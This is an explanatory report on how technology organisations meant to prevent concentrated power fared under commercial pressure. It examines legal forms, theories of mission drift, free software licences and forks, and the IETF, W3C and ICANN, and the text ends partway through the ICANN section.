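# How technology organisations founded to prevent concentrated power fared under commercial pressure

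## What an anti-concentration mission is and the ways it can be lost

Since the mid-1980s, programmers, engineers and researchers have founded organisations to stop a few companies or governments from controlling software, the internet or artificial intelligence. Such a founding purpose is an anti-concentration mission. Most of these organisations began as nonprofits, and many came to rely on money from the industry they hoped to keep open.

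The missions vary in what they promise. Richard Stallman left MIT's AI laboratory to write GNU, an operating system that anyone could copy and change. In *The GNU Manifesto*, he told users they would "no longer be at the mercy of one programmer or company". Mozilla (2007), which makes the Firefox browser, described the internet as "a global public resource that must remain open and accessible". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged in its Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

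Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Stallman's included a rule that no distributor may restrict further redistribution of GNU, and anyone can read a licence to see whether the rule holds. Mozilla's manifesto welcomes commercial involvement and calls for a balance between profit and public benefit, but gives no way to measure that balance. OpenAI's promise depends on the meaning of "unduly", which OpenAI itself decides.

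### Four outcomes

Critics who accuse an organisation of selling out may mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence.

An organisation has kept its mission if it still does what its founding text promised and enough people use the result that the dominant firms must take account of it. The licence, product or standard itself is the evidence for the first condition, and usage or market share is the evidence for the second.

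Mission drift is a lasting change in what an organisation does, away from its founding purpose. Testing for it means comparing conduct in the early years with conduct now, and checking whether the change outlasted the crisis or the managers that produced it. The wording of a mission is poor evidence of drift, whether it changes or stays the same. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still promised that OpenAI would resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". That promise is close in spirit to the Charter, but it does not show whether the company's conduct has changed in between.

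Capture means that control passes to the interests the organisation was founded to check. The evidence for it is that those interests can appoint and remove a majority of the board, or veto its main decisions. A company that pays most of an organisation's bills but has no such power still has influence, perhaps a great deal, and the organisation may drift under that influence without being captured. Capture also happens without drift, since new controllers may have no reason to change anything for some years.

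An organisation can also keep its mission but be too weak to affect the market. Its conduct matches its founding text, but a few firms still control the technology, and they would not change a price, a contract term or a design if it closed. An organisation can end up in this position without changing its behaviour, because its users leave.

### Legal forms

An organisation's legal form largely determines who can change its mission and who can sue over it. In the United States, 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(6) are federal tax categories, while state law sets most of the rules on boards and lawsuits.

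| Form | Who chooses directors | Who may take profits | Who may sue over the purpose | What a state attorney general can do about a sale of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Usually the sitting board; sometimes voting members | Nobody | The attorney general; in many states also directors and voting members | Investigate, ask a court to stop the sale, recover assets |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Usually the member companies | Nobody while it operates; members benefit from its services | Members, directors and officers | Little, unless it holds assets in charitable trust |
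| Taxable subsidiary of a charity | The parent charity, as shareholder | The parent and any outside investors | Shareholders; the attorney general can sue the parent | Act through the parent |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nothing under charity law, unless a charity owns shares |
| Purpose trust that holds shares or voting rights | Trustees choose some or all of the company's directors; the trust deed fixes who chooses trustees | The purpose in the deed receives whatever the trust earns | The attorney general if the purpose is charitable; otherwise usually an enforcer under the deed or a court order | Supervise charitable trusts; little over others |

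In most writing on AI companies, a "public benefit corporation" (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' returns. In California, however, the term means a charity, and the for-profit version is called a "benefit corporation".

California is a useful example of an attorney general's powers because Mozilla, OpenAI and several similar organisations have their headquarters there. The state's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* says that a charity's assets belong irrevocably to charitable purposes. A board that no longer wants to run the charity may dissolve it, but must pass the assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. A charity also needs the attorney general's written consent before converting into or merging with a for-profit company.

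Selling the assets is easier. Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code generally requires 20 days' written notice before a charity disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, and no notice if the deal falls within its usual course of activities. The California Attorney General estimates that an audit takes between six months and a few years, so an official who objects to a sale must negotiate or go to court long before an audit could establish the facts. After a sale, the Attorney General can seek penalties, the return of charitable funds, the removal of directors and the charity's dissolution.

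Attorneys general do sometimes step in. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey, and the trust dropped the sale. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) cites a study of the case by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, who argued that the state's intervention reduced both shareholder value and social welfare. A power to block sales protects an organisation's purpose, but it can also protect managers who are doing a poor job.

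Trade associations get much less of this attention. California treats them as mutual benefit corporations, which exist for their members, and its attorney general often leaves disputes to the members, who can sue. Section 7913 of the California Corporations Code requires an association to give notice of a sale only if it holds assets in charitable trust. If the member companies agree to sell the association's main asset, they may not have to tell any public official.

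The parent's control over a subsidiary matters most. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* explains that attorneys general can sue a nonprofit over a business because the nonprofit directly controls it. Once control moves elsewhere, they can still supervise the nonprofit, but the nonprofit may lack the power to carry out a court's judgment. Tax officials look at control too. Burton Weisbrod's *The Pitfalls of Profits* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2004) gives the example of St. David's, a nonprofit hospital system in Texas that partnered with the for-profit chain Columbia/HCA in 1996. The Internal Revenue Service ruled that St. David's had not kept clear control and had forfeited its tax exemption, which cost it more than $1.1 million for 1996 alone. A jury later restored the exemption.

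The weakness of a public benefit corporation is that the people who can enforce its purpose also receive its profits. A purpose trust can address this by giving some or all of the shareholders' votes to trustees who have no claim on the profits. The AI company Anthropic combines the two forms. Purpose trusts are older than AI. Hwang and Lund cite the Scott Trust, the only shareholder of the company that publishes the Guardian newspaper.

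### Why a ban on paying out profits earns trust

Unlike other businesses, charities may not distribute their surplus to the people who control them, a rule scholars call the non-distribution constraint. According to IRS technical guidance, a 501(c)(3) organisation may not let any of its net earnings benefit a private shareholder or individual. It may still pay salaries and build up a surplus.

The law professor Henry Hansmann gave the standard account of the nonprofit form's value in 1980, under the name "contract failure". Some buyers cannot judge what they are buying. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals, and a donor who pays for famine relief abroad does not see the food arrive. A for-profit seller could cut quality in such a market and keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to do so because they cannot keep the money themselves, and buyers who know this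 will prefer the nonprofit. The same reasoning applies to a browser or a messaging service, since few users can tell what the software does with their data.

Weisbrod collected evidence that supports Hansmann's view. In one study, for-profit nursing homes gave patients more than four times as many sedatives as church-run homes did, though the patients had been about equally ill on admission. Sedated patients are cheaper to look after. Dialysis sessions were longer and death rates lower at nonprofit centres. The sedative result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the church-run homes' religious commitment may explain it as well as their legal form does. Nonprofit hospitals also gave only slightly more free care than for-profit ones.

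An early critic, Ellman (1982), argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that the theory fits donor-funded nonprofits but confuses the case of those built to serve their customers, which solve a different problem and need different law. That objection bears directly on trade associations, whose members pay for something they can inspect. Hwang and Lund note that nonprofits also own successful makers of beer, sweets and furniture, whose products any customer can judge. They think a specific purpose can direct and motivate managers, and so partly replace shareholder oversight.

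*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. Providing poor quality saves effort as well as money, so a manager who cannot take profits can still benefit by working less. And if nonprofit status did attract buyers, untrustworthy providers could easily adopt it.

Even if Hansmann was right, his argument covers only one danger. The constraint stops insiders from taking money out, but a charity's board can comply with it and still move the organisation far from its original purpose.

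### Four explanations of drift

The sociologists and economists who studied this problem were mostly thinking of hospitals, political parties and ordinary companies. Their explanations still lead to predictions that can be tested against the history of a technology organisation.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) argues that a supplier has power over an organisation that cannot function without its resource and has few other places to get it. According to *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008), Pfeffer and Salancik also argue that powerful suppliers will try to influence the choice of executives, and that giving in to one demand leads to more because the supplier learns that pressure works. If they are right, an organisation's conduct should move towards the interests of its largest payer, and move back when it finds other income. An organisation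 that lived on one company's money and went on damaging that company's business for years would count against them. Nienhüser found the theory well supported overall, but noted that it does not specify when an organisation will comply and when it will resist.

A hypothetical example shows why the size of a payer matters. Suppose a nonprofit takes in $100 million a year, spends $95 million and has $60 million in reserve. If a payer providing 10% of its income leaves, income falls to $90 million, leaving a yearly gap of $5 million. The reserve could cover that gap for twelve years, or the board could close it by cutting spending by about 5%. If a payer providing 85% leaves, income falls to $15 million and the gap is $80 million. The reserve would then last nine months, and the board would have to cut spending by 84% to balance the budget. The second payer is 8.5 times as large as the first,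 but losing it creates a gap 16 times as large, because the original $5 million surplus offsets half of the smaller loss and almost none of the larger one.

The board facing the small payer can refuse nearly any demand, but the other board, in a position like Mozilla's with its income from Google, can refuse only if someone else would pay. If a rival would replace half of the lost money, the gap shrinks to $37.5 million and the reserve lasts about 19 months, which may be long enough to reorganise. Assessing dependence therefore requires looking at both a payer's share of income and the alternative sources. That share can also understate dependence, since an organisation may be unable to run without a resource that makes up only a small part of its budget.

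Michels (1915) argued in *Political parties* that the cause of drift lies inside the organisation. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that any large membership body ends up under a small group of leaders, who come to care more about preserving the organisation than about its members' aims. On this view, an organisation can drift even if no outsider is paying it. Drift should appear as the organisation grows and the same people stay in charge, and it should serve those people's interests. A self-perpetuating board, whose sitting members choose their successors, looks especially vulnerable to this kind of drift.

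In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested the iron law of oligarchy on 683 large wikis, websites that volunteers write together, using the full record of edits from 2004 to April 2010. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors was associated with 19% lower odds of an appointment. Existing administrators did more of the administrative work and reversed more edits by experienced contributors. This is good evidence that early leaders entrench themselves, but weaker evidence that aims change, since an administrator who reverses an edit may be defending the project's purpose. Some of the wikis also stayed fairly democratic, so the law is less strict than the word "iron" implies.

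Weisbrod saw commercial income itself as the danger, because earning money takes up managers' attention and draws an organisation towards customers who can pay. One of his examples was the YMCA, whose gyms had spread into wealthy districts. Critics accused it of leaving poor districts behind, while the YMCA replied that its richer branches often subsidised poorer members. Weisbrod's explanation differs from Pfeffer and Salancik's when an organisation has thousands of small customers. None of them could threaten it, but Weisbrod would still expect the mission to slip as sales grew.

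His cases do not all end in drift. In 1997 the American Medical Association sold the appliance maker Sunbeam exclusive use of its logo to promote products. More than 2,700 members resigned, the chief executive lost his job, and the association paid over $10 million to settle Sunbeam's suit for breach of contract. The members' revolt kept the lapse short. Worth's *How Non Profits Can Use Business as a Force for Good* also offers evidence against drift. It describes research on 14 years of grant applications to a Canadian funder, in which nonprofits learned over time to tie their commercial work more closely to their social goals. But applicants have good reason to describe themselves that way to a funder, so the finding is better evidence of how they presented their plans than of what they did.

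The remaining explanation is that the organisation needs more capital than donations can supply. A charity cannot sell shares, because it cannot pay a return on them. If its work requires billions before any income arrives, it must find very large gifts, borrow, or move the work into a company that can pay investors. Drift of this kind should begin when the organisation raises money, and should appear in the rules on profit and board seats before it appears in the product.

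Pressure from investors should also be absent where the work needs little money. Stallman asked for donated machines, some money and part-time labour. He could manage with that because Unix, the system he was replacing, consisted of hundreds of small programs that volunteers could rewrite one at a time. OpenAI already expected to need "substantial resources" when it wrote its Charter, and Altman wrote in 2026 of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Finding a second investor helps less than finding a second source of income does when an organisation depends on one customer. A second investor weakens the first one's bargaining position, but both still want a return.

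## Free software licences as protection, from 1985

At MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s, programmers gave their code to anyone who asked for it. The practice collapsed in 1981, when a spin-off called Symbolics hired nearly all of them. The laboratory's administrators then put a proprietary operating system on its next computer. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman also recalls that the laboratory's printer lacked useful features, and that someone who had its source code refused to give it to him because of a nondisclosure agreement. He resigned in January 1984 so that MIT could not claim to own GNU. In 1985 he and some friends founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), a charity, to pay for GNU's development.

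The FSF promises users that they may run a program for any purpose, change it, and pass on copies with or without their changes. It was first funded by sales of tapes and manuals, and now gets most of its money from members' dues. Stallman gives no figure for its largest contributor, but money that comes mainly from many individuals gives none of them much influence over it. A small group of voting members, which includes the directors, elects the board, and paying dues does not give a member a vote. The board is therefore close to self-perpetuating. Later directors could change the FSF's policies, but they cannot revoke licences it has already granted.

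### How the GPL works

Stallman could have given GNU away without conditions. MIT had nearly done so with the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix screens. Its permissive licence let anyone build a proprietary version. Computer makers included X in their own systems but withheld the source code and imposed nondisclosure agreements, so most users of X had a copy they could neither share nor change.

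The GNU General Public License (GPL) was his answer. WatersTechnology's *Court case probes open-source licenses as movement stands at crossroads* dates the first version to February 1989. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) works as follows:

1. The author of a program holds the copyright in it, so nobody else may change or distribute it without permission.
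2. The licence gives everyone that permission for as long as the copyright lasts, and the author cannot revoke it while the user keeps to the conditions. Nobody has to sign anything. Since nothing else permits changing or distributing the program, anyone who does either has accepted the licence.
3. Anyone who distributes a modified version must put the whole of it under the GPL, make the source code available and add no restrictions, such as a royalty. This is the copyleft condition. Each recipient receives a licence directly from the original authors.
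4. A distributor who breaks a condition loses the permission and infringes copyright by carrying on. First-time offenders who put things right within 30 days of a notice get it back permanently. People who received copies from the offender keep their rights throughout.

The licence therefore needs no new law or regulator, but somebody has to sue to enforce it. In December 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, sued 14 makers of consumer electronics. According to Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again*, 13 of them settled or entered talks. Westinghouse, which had put a GPL program called BusyBox in its televisions, did not comply, and a federal court entered a default judgment against it.

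A more recent case tests whether buyers, and not only copyright holders, can enforce the licence. Vizio sells televisions that run Linux, and makes money from advertising and from data on what its customers watch. The Software Freedom Conservancy bought some of Vizio's sets from 2018 onwards and asked for the source code, as heise online's *TV Software* reports. In October 2021 it sued Vizio in California as a customer the licence is meant to benefit, seeking the code but no money.

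By January 2026 the court had ruled for Vizio on part of the case (DLA Piper, 2026). The judge found that version 2 of the GPL, which covers Linux, does not require a manufacturer to keep a television working after its owner installs modified software. Version 3 does require makers of consumer products to supply whatever an owner needs to install a modified version, but Linux never adopted it. The trial had been due in January 2026, but in May Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software* gave the new date as August, almost five years after the Conservancy sued.

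### Two contracts that bind later owners

A licence restrains the people who receive a program but not the copyright holder, who can release the next version on any terms. Moglen explains in *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors* that in US law only the copyright holder can normally enforce the licence, and that enforcement for a program with many authors needs the cooperation of all of them. The FSF therefore asks contributors to the programs it owns to sign their copyright over to it. This made the problem larger for the FSF, because a hostile board, or a buyer of its copyrights, would have all the rights it needed to make GNU's next versions proprietary.

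The assignment contract addresses this danger. In an older version, the Free Software Foundation promises that whenever it "or its assignees" distribute the contributor's work, or anything based on it, the terms will permanently let anyone redistribute copies under the same terms. It also promises to supply the source code. The foundation can sell the copyrights, but the buyer is bound by the promise. Each contributor has a separate contract.

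The promise is narrower than the GPL. It guarantees free redistribution with source code, but does not name a licence. The FSF also writes new versions of the GPL, and many programs allow use under "any later version". A captured FSF could publish a weak version 4 that freed companies from the copyleft condition in those programs. Under the GPL, new versions need only be "similar in spirit" to the current one. Users could still choose the old version, so the free copies would survive, but companies could put the code into proprietary products.

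Giving up assignment carries a different risk. LWN's *Kuhn: It Matters Who Owns Your Copylefted Copyrights* reports Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy warning that if projects such as GCC, the GNU compiler, stop assigning copyright to a charity and do nothing else, contributors' employers will own most of the code within some years.

The second contract concerns Qt, a toolkit of ready-made windows, menus and buttons. KDE's volunteers used Qt to build a desktop for Linux, but a Norwegian company, Trolltech, owned it. The Qt Company, a later owner, says KDE wanted to be sure that Qt would remain available even if another firm acquired Trolltech or Trolltech went bankrupt. In 1998 Trolltech and KDE's legal body, KDE e.V., created the KDE Free Qt Foundation and signed an agreement with it.

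Under the current terms, as KDE describes them, the foundation may publish Qt under a permissive BSD-style licence if the owner stops releasing Qt under the required free licences, or does not put a version under those licences within 12 months of its release. The agreement survives a takeover, merger or bankruptcy. The owner and KDE e.V. each appoint two members of the foundation's board, and KDE's two decide tied votes, so the owner cannot loosen the terms alone.

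The permissive licence gives the threat its force, although it looks like an odd choice for a body that wants free software. Knoll (2016) wrote for The Qt Company, in *New agreement with the KDE Free Qt Foundation*, that commercial sales pay for most of Qt's development. The customers pay largely to avoid copyleft. Under a BSD licence they could build proprietary products on Qt without paying, so an owner that closed Qt would risk losing its main income. A public release would be less automatic than many users believe. In a mailing-list exchange preserved by Terrier (2020), in *Changes to Qt offering*, the developer Thiago Macieira pointed out that the foundation receives the code under the BSD licence and need not publish it. It could instead give the code to one new company to restart the business.

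Qt has since changed hands several times. Nokia bought Trolltech in 2008 and signed a revised agreement in 2009. In July 2012, with Nokia's commitment in doubt, KDE (2012) declared that the obligation would pass to any buyer. Digia bought Qt that September and signed a letter accepting all the terms. Digia later moved Qt into The Qt Company, now Qt Group, which signed a similar letter in 2015 and then a wider agreement. The older agreement had covered desktop Linux and Android. In *Qt is Guaranteed to Stay Free and Open*, Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2016) reported that the new agreement added Windows, macOS and iOS, though only for as long as the company supports those systems.

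The hardest test came in 2020. In January the company announced that it would restrict long-term-support releases, which receive fixes for years, to paying customers, according to LinuxReviews' *Qt Could Go Proprietary, KDE Relationship And Qt-Based Free Software In Jeopardy*. The two sides had already been negotiating for about two years, according to ifrOSS's *QT, KDE and Corona (maybe)*. In April Olaf Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's members on the foundation's board, reported that the company was considering withholding every new release from free users for the first 12 months because of the pandemic. The company replied that this did not reflect its plans. In *Changes in Qt offering and the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020), KDE e.V. told developers that it would look for a way forward through the foundation.

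The company did not carry out the wider plan, but it kept the January restriction. Paying customers received Qt 5.15.3 in early 2021 and everyone else about a year later, close to the limit in the contract. The agreement stopped the company from closing Qt, but not from treating free users worse. KDE's history of the agreement does not mention the foundation ever using its right to release the code. The threat that it could still mattered to developers who relied on Qt. One wrote in Calligra's *About “Qt offering changes 2020”* (2020) that the agreement was why he had always felt able to build on Qt.

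### The hosted-service gap

Copyleft takes effect when somebody distributes a program. In 1989 that covered nearly every way of making money from software. But a company that lets customers use a program on its servers over the internet doesn't give them a copy. Under version 3 of the GPL, "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" does not count as distribution. A cloud company may therefore speed up a GPL database, rent out access and keep its changes secret.

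The FSF knew about this gap and left it in the GPL. A draft of version 3 had let authors require that modified versions keep any built-in way of delivering source code. The Free Software Foundation (2007) dropped the clause because it dictated technology and would have made no sense for a program adapted to a protocol that can't deliver files. Some developers wanted a general rule for servers instead, but most commenters strongly opposed it, according to FSFE's *FSF releases GNU Affero GPL addressing SaaS*. The FSF put the rule into a separate, optional licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets others use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code.

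The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* acknowledges that reading the source code does not give users control over a computer that belongs to somebody else, or show them what other software on it is examining their data. The GNU Project sees no licence condition that would help. It advises people to refuse services that do their computing for them, but few have followed that advice.

The AGPL has another weakness for a company that depends on selling its own hosted version of a program. A competitor that runs the program unmodified doesn't have to pay or publish any code, and even one that modifies it can keep its separate billing, backup and monitoring software secret.

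### Companies that changed their licences

MongoDB, which makes a database of the same name, ran into that weakness. In October 2018 it moved from the AGPL to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone who sells the program as a service under the SSPL must also publish the software they use to manage and host it. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not recognise the SSPL as one. Three months later Amazon launched DocumentDB, a service that accepts MongoDB's commands without using its server code. No licence could have prevented that, because copyright protects a program's code but doesn't stop others from writing a different program that does the same job. MongoDB has kept the SSPL, and no lasting fork of its database has followed.

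About 18 projects moved from open-source licences to more restrictive ones between 2018 and 2024, according to Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*. She studied three that led to forks: the search engine Elasticsearch, the tool for setting up cloud computers Terraform, and the fast database Redis. For each, she counted commits (individual changes to the code) and traced the employers of the people who made them. The table gives the number of regular contributors from outside the company and, in brackets, their share of all commits.

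| Program and owner | Licence change | Fork | Outsiders in the year before | Outsiders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, Elastic | 3 February 2021 | OpenSearch, 12 April 2021 | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) in the first year |
| Terraform, HashiCorp | 10 August 2023 | OpenTofu, 25 August 2023 | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) in the first year |
| Redis, Redis | 20 March 2024 | Valkey, 28 March 2024 | 12 (54%) | 0 in the first six months |

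Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no outside contributors to lose. Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors, including employees of Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. Most of them moved to Valkey. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies, including 18 who had worked on Redis.

OpenTofu had 31 contributors from 11 organisations in its first year. None had contributed to Terraform before, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new lines. Amazon started OpenSearch alone, and Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the new lines in the first year and 63% in the year to September 2024. Foster concludes that forks are more diverse than the originals, especially if they begin at a neutral body such as the Linux Foundation. This trade association has hosted OpenTofu and Valkey from the start. Her figures do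 not count users or work on design, documentation and support.

Elastic and Redis both said that large cloud providers were selling their software as a service, taking the revenue and giving too little back. HashiCorp complained of competitors that did not put in the same effort. Commit counts show that outsiders, including Amazon's staff, wrote under 1% of new lines in Elasticsearch. This is consistent with Elastic's complaint, but Foster reads it as a sign that the company never built a community of contributors.

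The complaint is harder to accept for Redis. In the last year under the old licence, outsiders made 319 commits and the company's regular contributors made 164. Redis employees added far more lines, but a few very large changes account for much of that. The cloud companies were doing a good part of the work, though they may still have earned more from Redis than they put in, which commit counts don't measure.

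Foster attributes the licence changes to pressure from investors, the fourth explanation of drift in the previous section. But she also cites Stephens of the research firm RedMonk, who examined several companies that had changed their licences and found no evidence that the change had affected their financial results.

All four companies could restrict their software because no binding commitment prevented it. Elasticsearch and Redis had permissive licences, which let anyone, including the owner, put the code into a restricted product. MongoDB and HashiCorp used forms of copyleft, so they needed rights from their outside contributors, which they had collected through contributor agreements. The GNU Project's *When a Company Asks For Your Copyright* warns that a contribution made under this kind of agreement may become "a donation to proprietary software" unless the company promises in return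 to keep it free, and supplies wording for such a promise. Redis had promised in a 2018 blog post that its core program would always stay under the BSD licence, but unlike Trolltech, it had not signed a contract with anyone who could enforce the promise.

Elastic and Redis have partly reversed their licence changes by adding the AGPL as an option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Their users can again choose a recognised open-source licence, but the AGPL is copyleft, which is less convenient for cloud companies than the earlier permissive licences. The forks continued anyway, and Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. HashiCorp kept its restrictive licence for Terraform when IBM completed its purchase of the company in February 2025.

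### What a licence could not protect

In each of the three forks, the old licence protected the code and the right to leave with it. Amazon built OpenSearch from Elasticsearch 7.10.2, and Valkey's founders started from Redis 7.2.4. Both were open source versions that Elastic and Redis could not withdraw. The right to leave also restrains owners who never face a fork, since they know their users could go. An earlier example is XFree86, a version of the X Window System. After it changed its licence in 2004, developers and companies moved to a fork called X.org, and the original died.

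Forking a program is expensive, however, so the right to do it is worth most to those who can afford to use it. An ordinary customer of Elastic could not have maintained a search engine, but Amazon, the company Elastic had accused of taking the value, could. Amazon also supplied 13 of Valkey's 29 regular contributors, more than any other company. Free licences kept these programs out of their owners' sole control, which also secured the supply of free software to the largest hosting companies. A customer who rents Valkey from Amazon can read and copy its code, but still depends on Amazon for the price, the data centre and the terms of service.

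Distribution is a similar weak point. Millions of televisions run Linux, but their makers decide what owners can install. The Linux licence gives owners a claim to the source code, which the Conservancy has spent years trying to enforce. A licence also cannot control market share, because no condition on copying can make people choose the free version.

The FSF has kept its mission, judging by its conduct. It still publishes GNU under copyleft, has sold no exceptions to the GPL, and still binds itself by contract to the people who give it their code. Companies as large as Amazon and IBM have to plan around the kind of licence it invented. Its influence is weakest over software that runs on somebody else's computer, which has made up a growing share of the world's computing since 1985.

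## Internet standards and naming bodies, from 1992

A user who dislikes a program's owner can fork the program, but a fork of the internet would be nearly useless, because computers can exchange data only if they follow the same protocols and a web address has to lead to the same place for everyone. Somebody must therefore choose one set of protocols and addresses for the whole world.

Three bodies emerged to make decisions about internet standards and names without leaving them to one company or government. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry data, and leaves decisions to whoever takes part. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages, and its members are organisations that pay dues. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and numeric addresses through a board of directors.

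### The IETF and rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began in 1986 as a meeting of 21 researchers and took its present shape after a revolt in 1992. The Internet Architecture Board, a small group of senior engineers, had proposed building the next Internet Protocol on a design from the official international standards bodies. IETF participants objected, and the board gave way. That July, David Clark of MIT told participants that the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". The IETF soon moved the power to approve standards from the board to a steering group.

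The IETF has no members. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves, not for their employers. The group's chair judges whether it has reached rough consensus. Pete Resnick's 2014 memo *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* explains that the group must answer every technical objection but need not satisfy everyone who raises one. Even a large majority cannot outvote one person who has found a real flaw in a design, so a company gains little by sending many participants. Ten volunteers, drawn by lot from recent participants with at most two from any one employer, choose the members of the IETF's steering group.

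The IETF's 2004 mission statement commits it to "decentralized control", though participants could change the statement by the same process as any other IETF text. Its largest funder is the Internet Society, a charity that usually provides about half of the IETF's income or more and gets most of its own money from .org domain names. The IETF has little to sell, since anyone may copy its documents and build products from them without charge.

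The IETF has resisted pressure from large companies. In 2016 a trade group for American banks asked it to keep an old method of exchanging encryption keys in the next version of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The banks used the method to inspect traffic on their own networks. The working group refused because the method also made it easier for others to decrypt recorded traffic, and published the standard without it in 2018.

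Google had more success with QUIC, a faster way of carrying web traffic, but it had to accept major changes. The working group replaced Google's encryption with TLS and changed much else, and Google adopted the result. Google could test QUIC on a vast scale because it owned both a popular browser and some of the busiest websites, and the rules on consensus do not reduce that advantage. Employers also pay for most participants' time.

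The IETF has kept its mission, but open protocols have not prevented concentration in the services that use them. Anyone can run an email server, yet a few companies host most people's mailboxes. The engineer Mark Nottingham argued in a 2023 internet memo, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, that standards bodies have only limited means of preventing such concentration.

### W3C and copy protection

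Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor, founded W3C at MIT in 1994 to keep the Web a single system that anyone could use. In 2017 W3C had more than 450 members, and the largest companies paid dues of about $77,000 a year, so each member supplied only a small part of W3C's income. Each member had one vote on a proposed standard, but Berners-Lee, as director, made the final decision.

W3C's main protection against control by one company is its patent policy. In 2001 W3C proposed letting members charge "reasonable" fees for patents needed to implement a standard. Free software developers protested, since nobody can collect a fee on every copy of a program that users may copy freely. The policy W3C adopted in 2003 requires organisations that work on a standard to license their essential patents royalty-free. A new browser maker can therefore follow W3C's standards without paying existing browser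 makers for those patents.

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed in 2012, put that openness in doubt. EME lets a website play copy-protected video as follows:

1. The page loads a video that the seller has encrypted.
2. The browser passes it to a content decryption module, a closed component that produces a request for a key.
3. The page sends the request to the seller's server, which checks that the viewer may watch and returns the key.
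4. The module decrypts the video and enforces the seller's restrictions.

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) standardises the messages between the web page and the decryption module, but not the module itself. Google, Microsoft and Apple each make their own, and a browser maker without one needs permission to use another company's.

Berners-Lee argued that refusing EME would not end copy protection. Film companies would insist on it, and viewers would have to use separate apps or plug-ins such as Flash, which had more access to their computers. Browsers could confine a decryption module more tightly. The main browsers had included EME before the final vote, so W3C could not have stopped it.

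The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights charity, had joined W3C to oppose EME. Its main concern was a US law that makes it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for some purposes that copyright allows. Companies could use this law to threaten researchers who exposed security flaws in the modules, or people who adapted videos for disabled viewers. As a compromise, the EFF proposed that W3C publish EME if members promised not to use such laws against people who had broken no other law. W3C did not require this promise.

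In July 2017 Berners-Lee approved EME, and the EFF gathered enough support to force the first appeal in W3C's history. In September, 108 members voted to publish the standard, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The 108 votes were 58% of the ballots but came from fewer than a quarter of all members. W3C published EME on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day. Its representative, Cory Doctorow, complained that W3C had abandoned consensus to satisfy companies that wanted control over how people used the Web.

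Berners-Lee had a good answer to those who wanted no EME at all, but a weaker one to the EFF's compromise, which accepted the technology and asked only for a limit on lawsuits. The concern about small browser makers soon proved justified. In 2019 the developer Samuel Maddock reported that Google had taken four months to reply to his request to use its module, then refused because his browser was open source.

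### HTML passes to the browser makers

Browser makers took over much of the work on HTML, the language of web pages, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In 2004 W3C's members rejected a proposal to extend HTML and favoured a stricter successor that would have been incompatible with many existing pages. Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group, WHATWG, to continue developing HTML. W3C later returned to HTML, but for years the two bodies published competing versions, and browser makers mostly followed WHATWG's.

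In May 2019 W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version of HTML. WHATWG would maintain HTML and the related DOM standard, which lets programs change a page, while W3C could comment and endorse finished drafts. Anyone can propose changes to WHATWG's standards, but new features generally need support from at least two browser makers. A steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla settles disputes. Mozilla was the only one of the four controlled by a charity, and its share of browser use was small and falling.

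Four browser makers have captured HTML, a standard that W3C's founder had wanted a wider membership to govern. They control it because a standard has no effect until browsers follow it, not because they paid dues, so the 2019 agreement mostly recognised control they already had. HTML remains free to copy and use, and WHATWG has its own patent rules. W3C still controls many other standards, including those for accessibility. In 2023 it became an independent charity whose members elect most of its board.

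### ICANN and the end of US oversight

Internet names and addresses need a central record so that no two organisations use the same one. In the mid-1990s Jon Postel, a researcher in California, kept the main lists under a US government contract. Another contract made the company Network Solutions the only seller of .com names, which cost $50 a year.

The US Commerce Department's White Paper of June 1998 proposed handing coordination to a private nonprofit, based on the principles of stability, competition, bottom-up decisions and representation of users worldwide. ICANN was incorporated that September as a California charity. It quickly increased competition by approving rival registrars, the companies that sell domain names, and retail prices fell.

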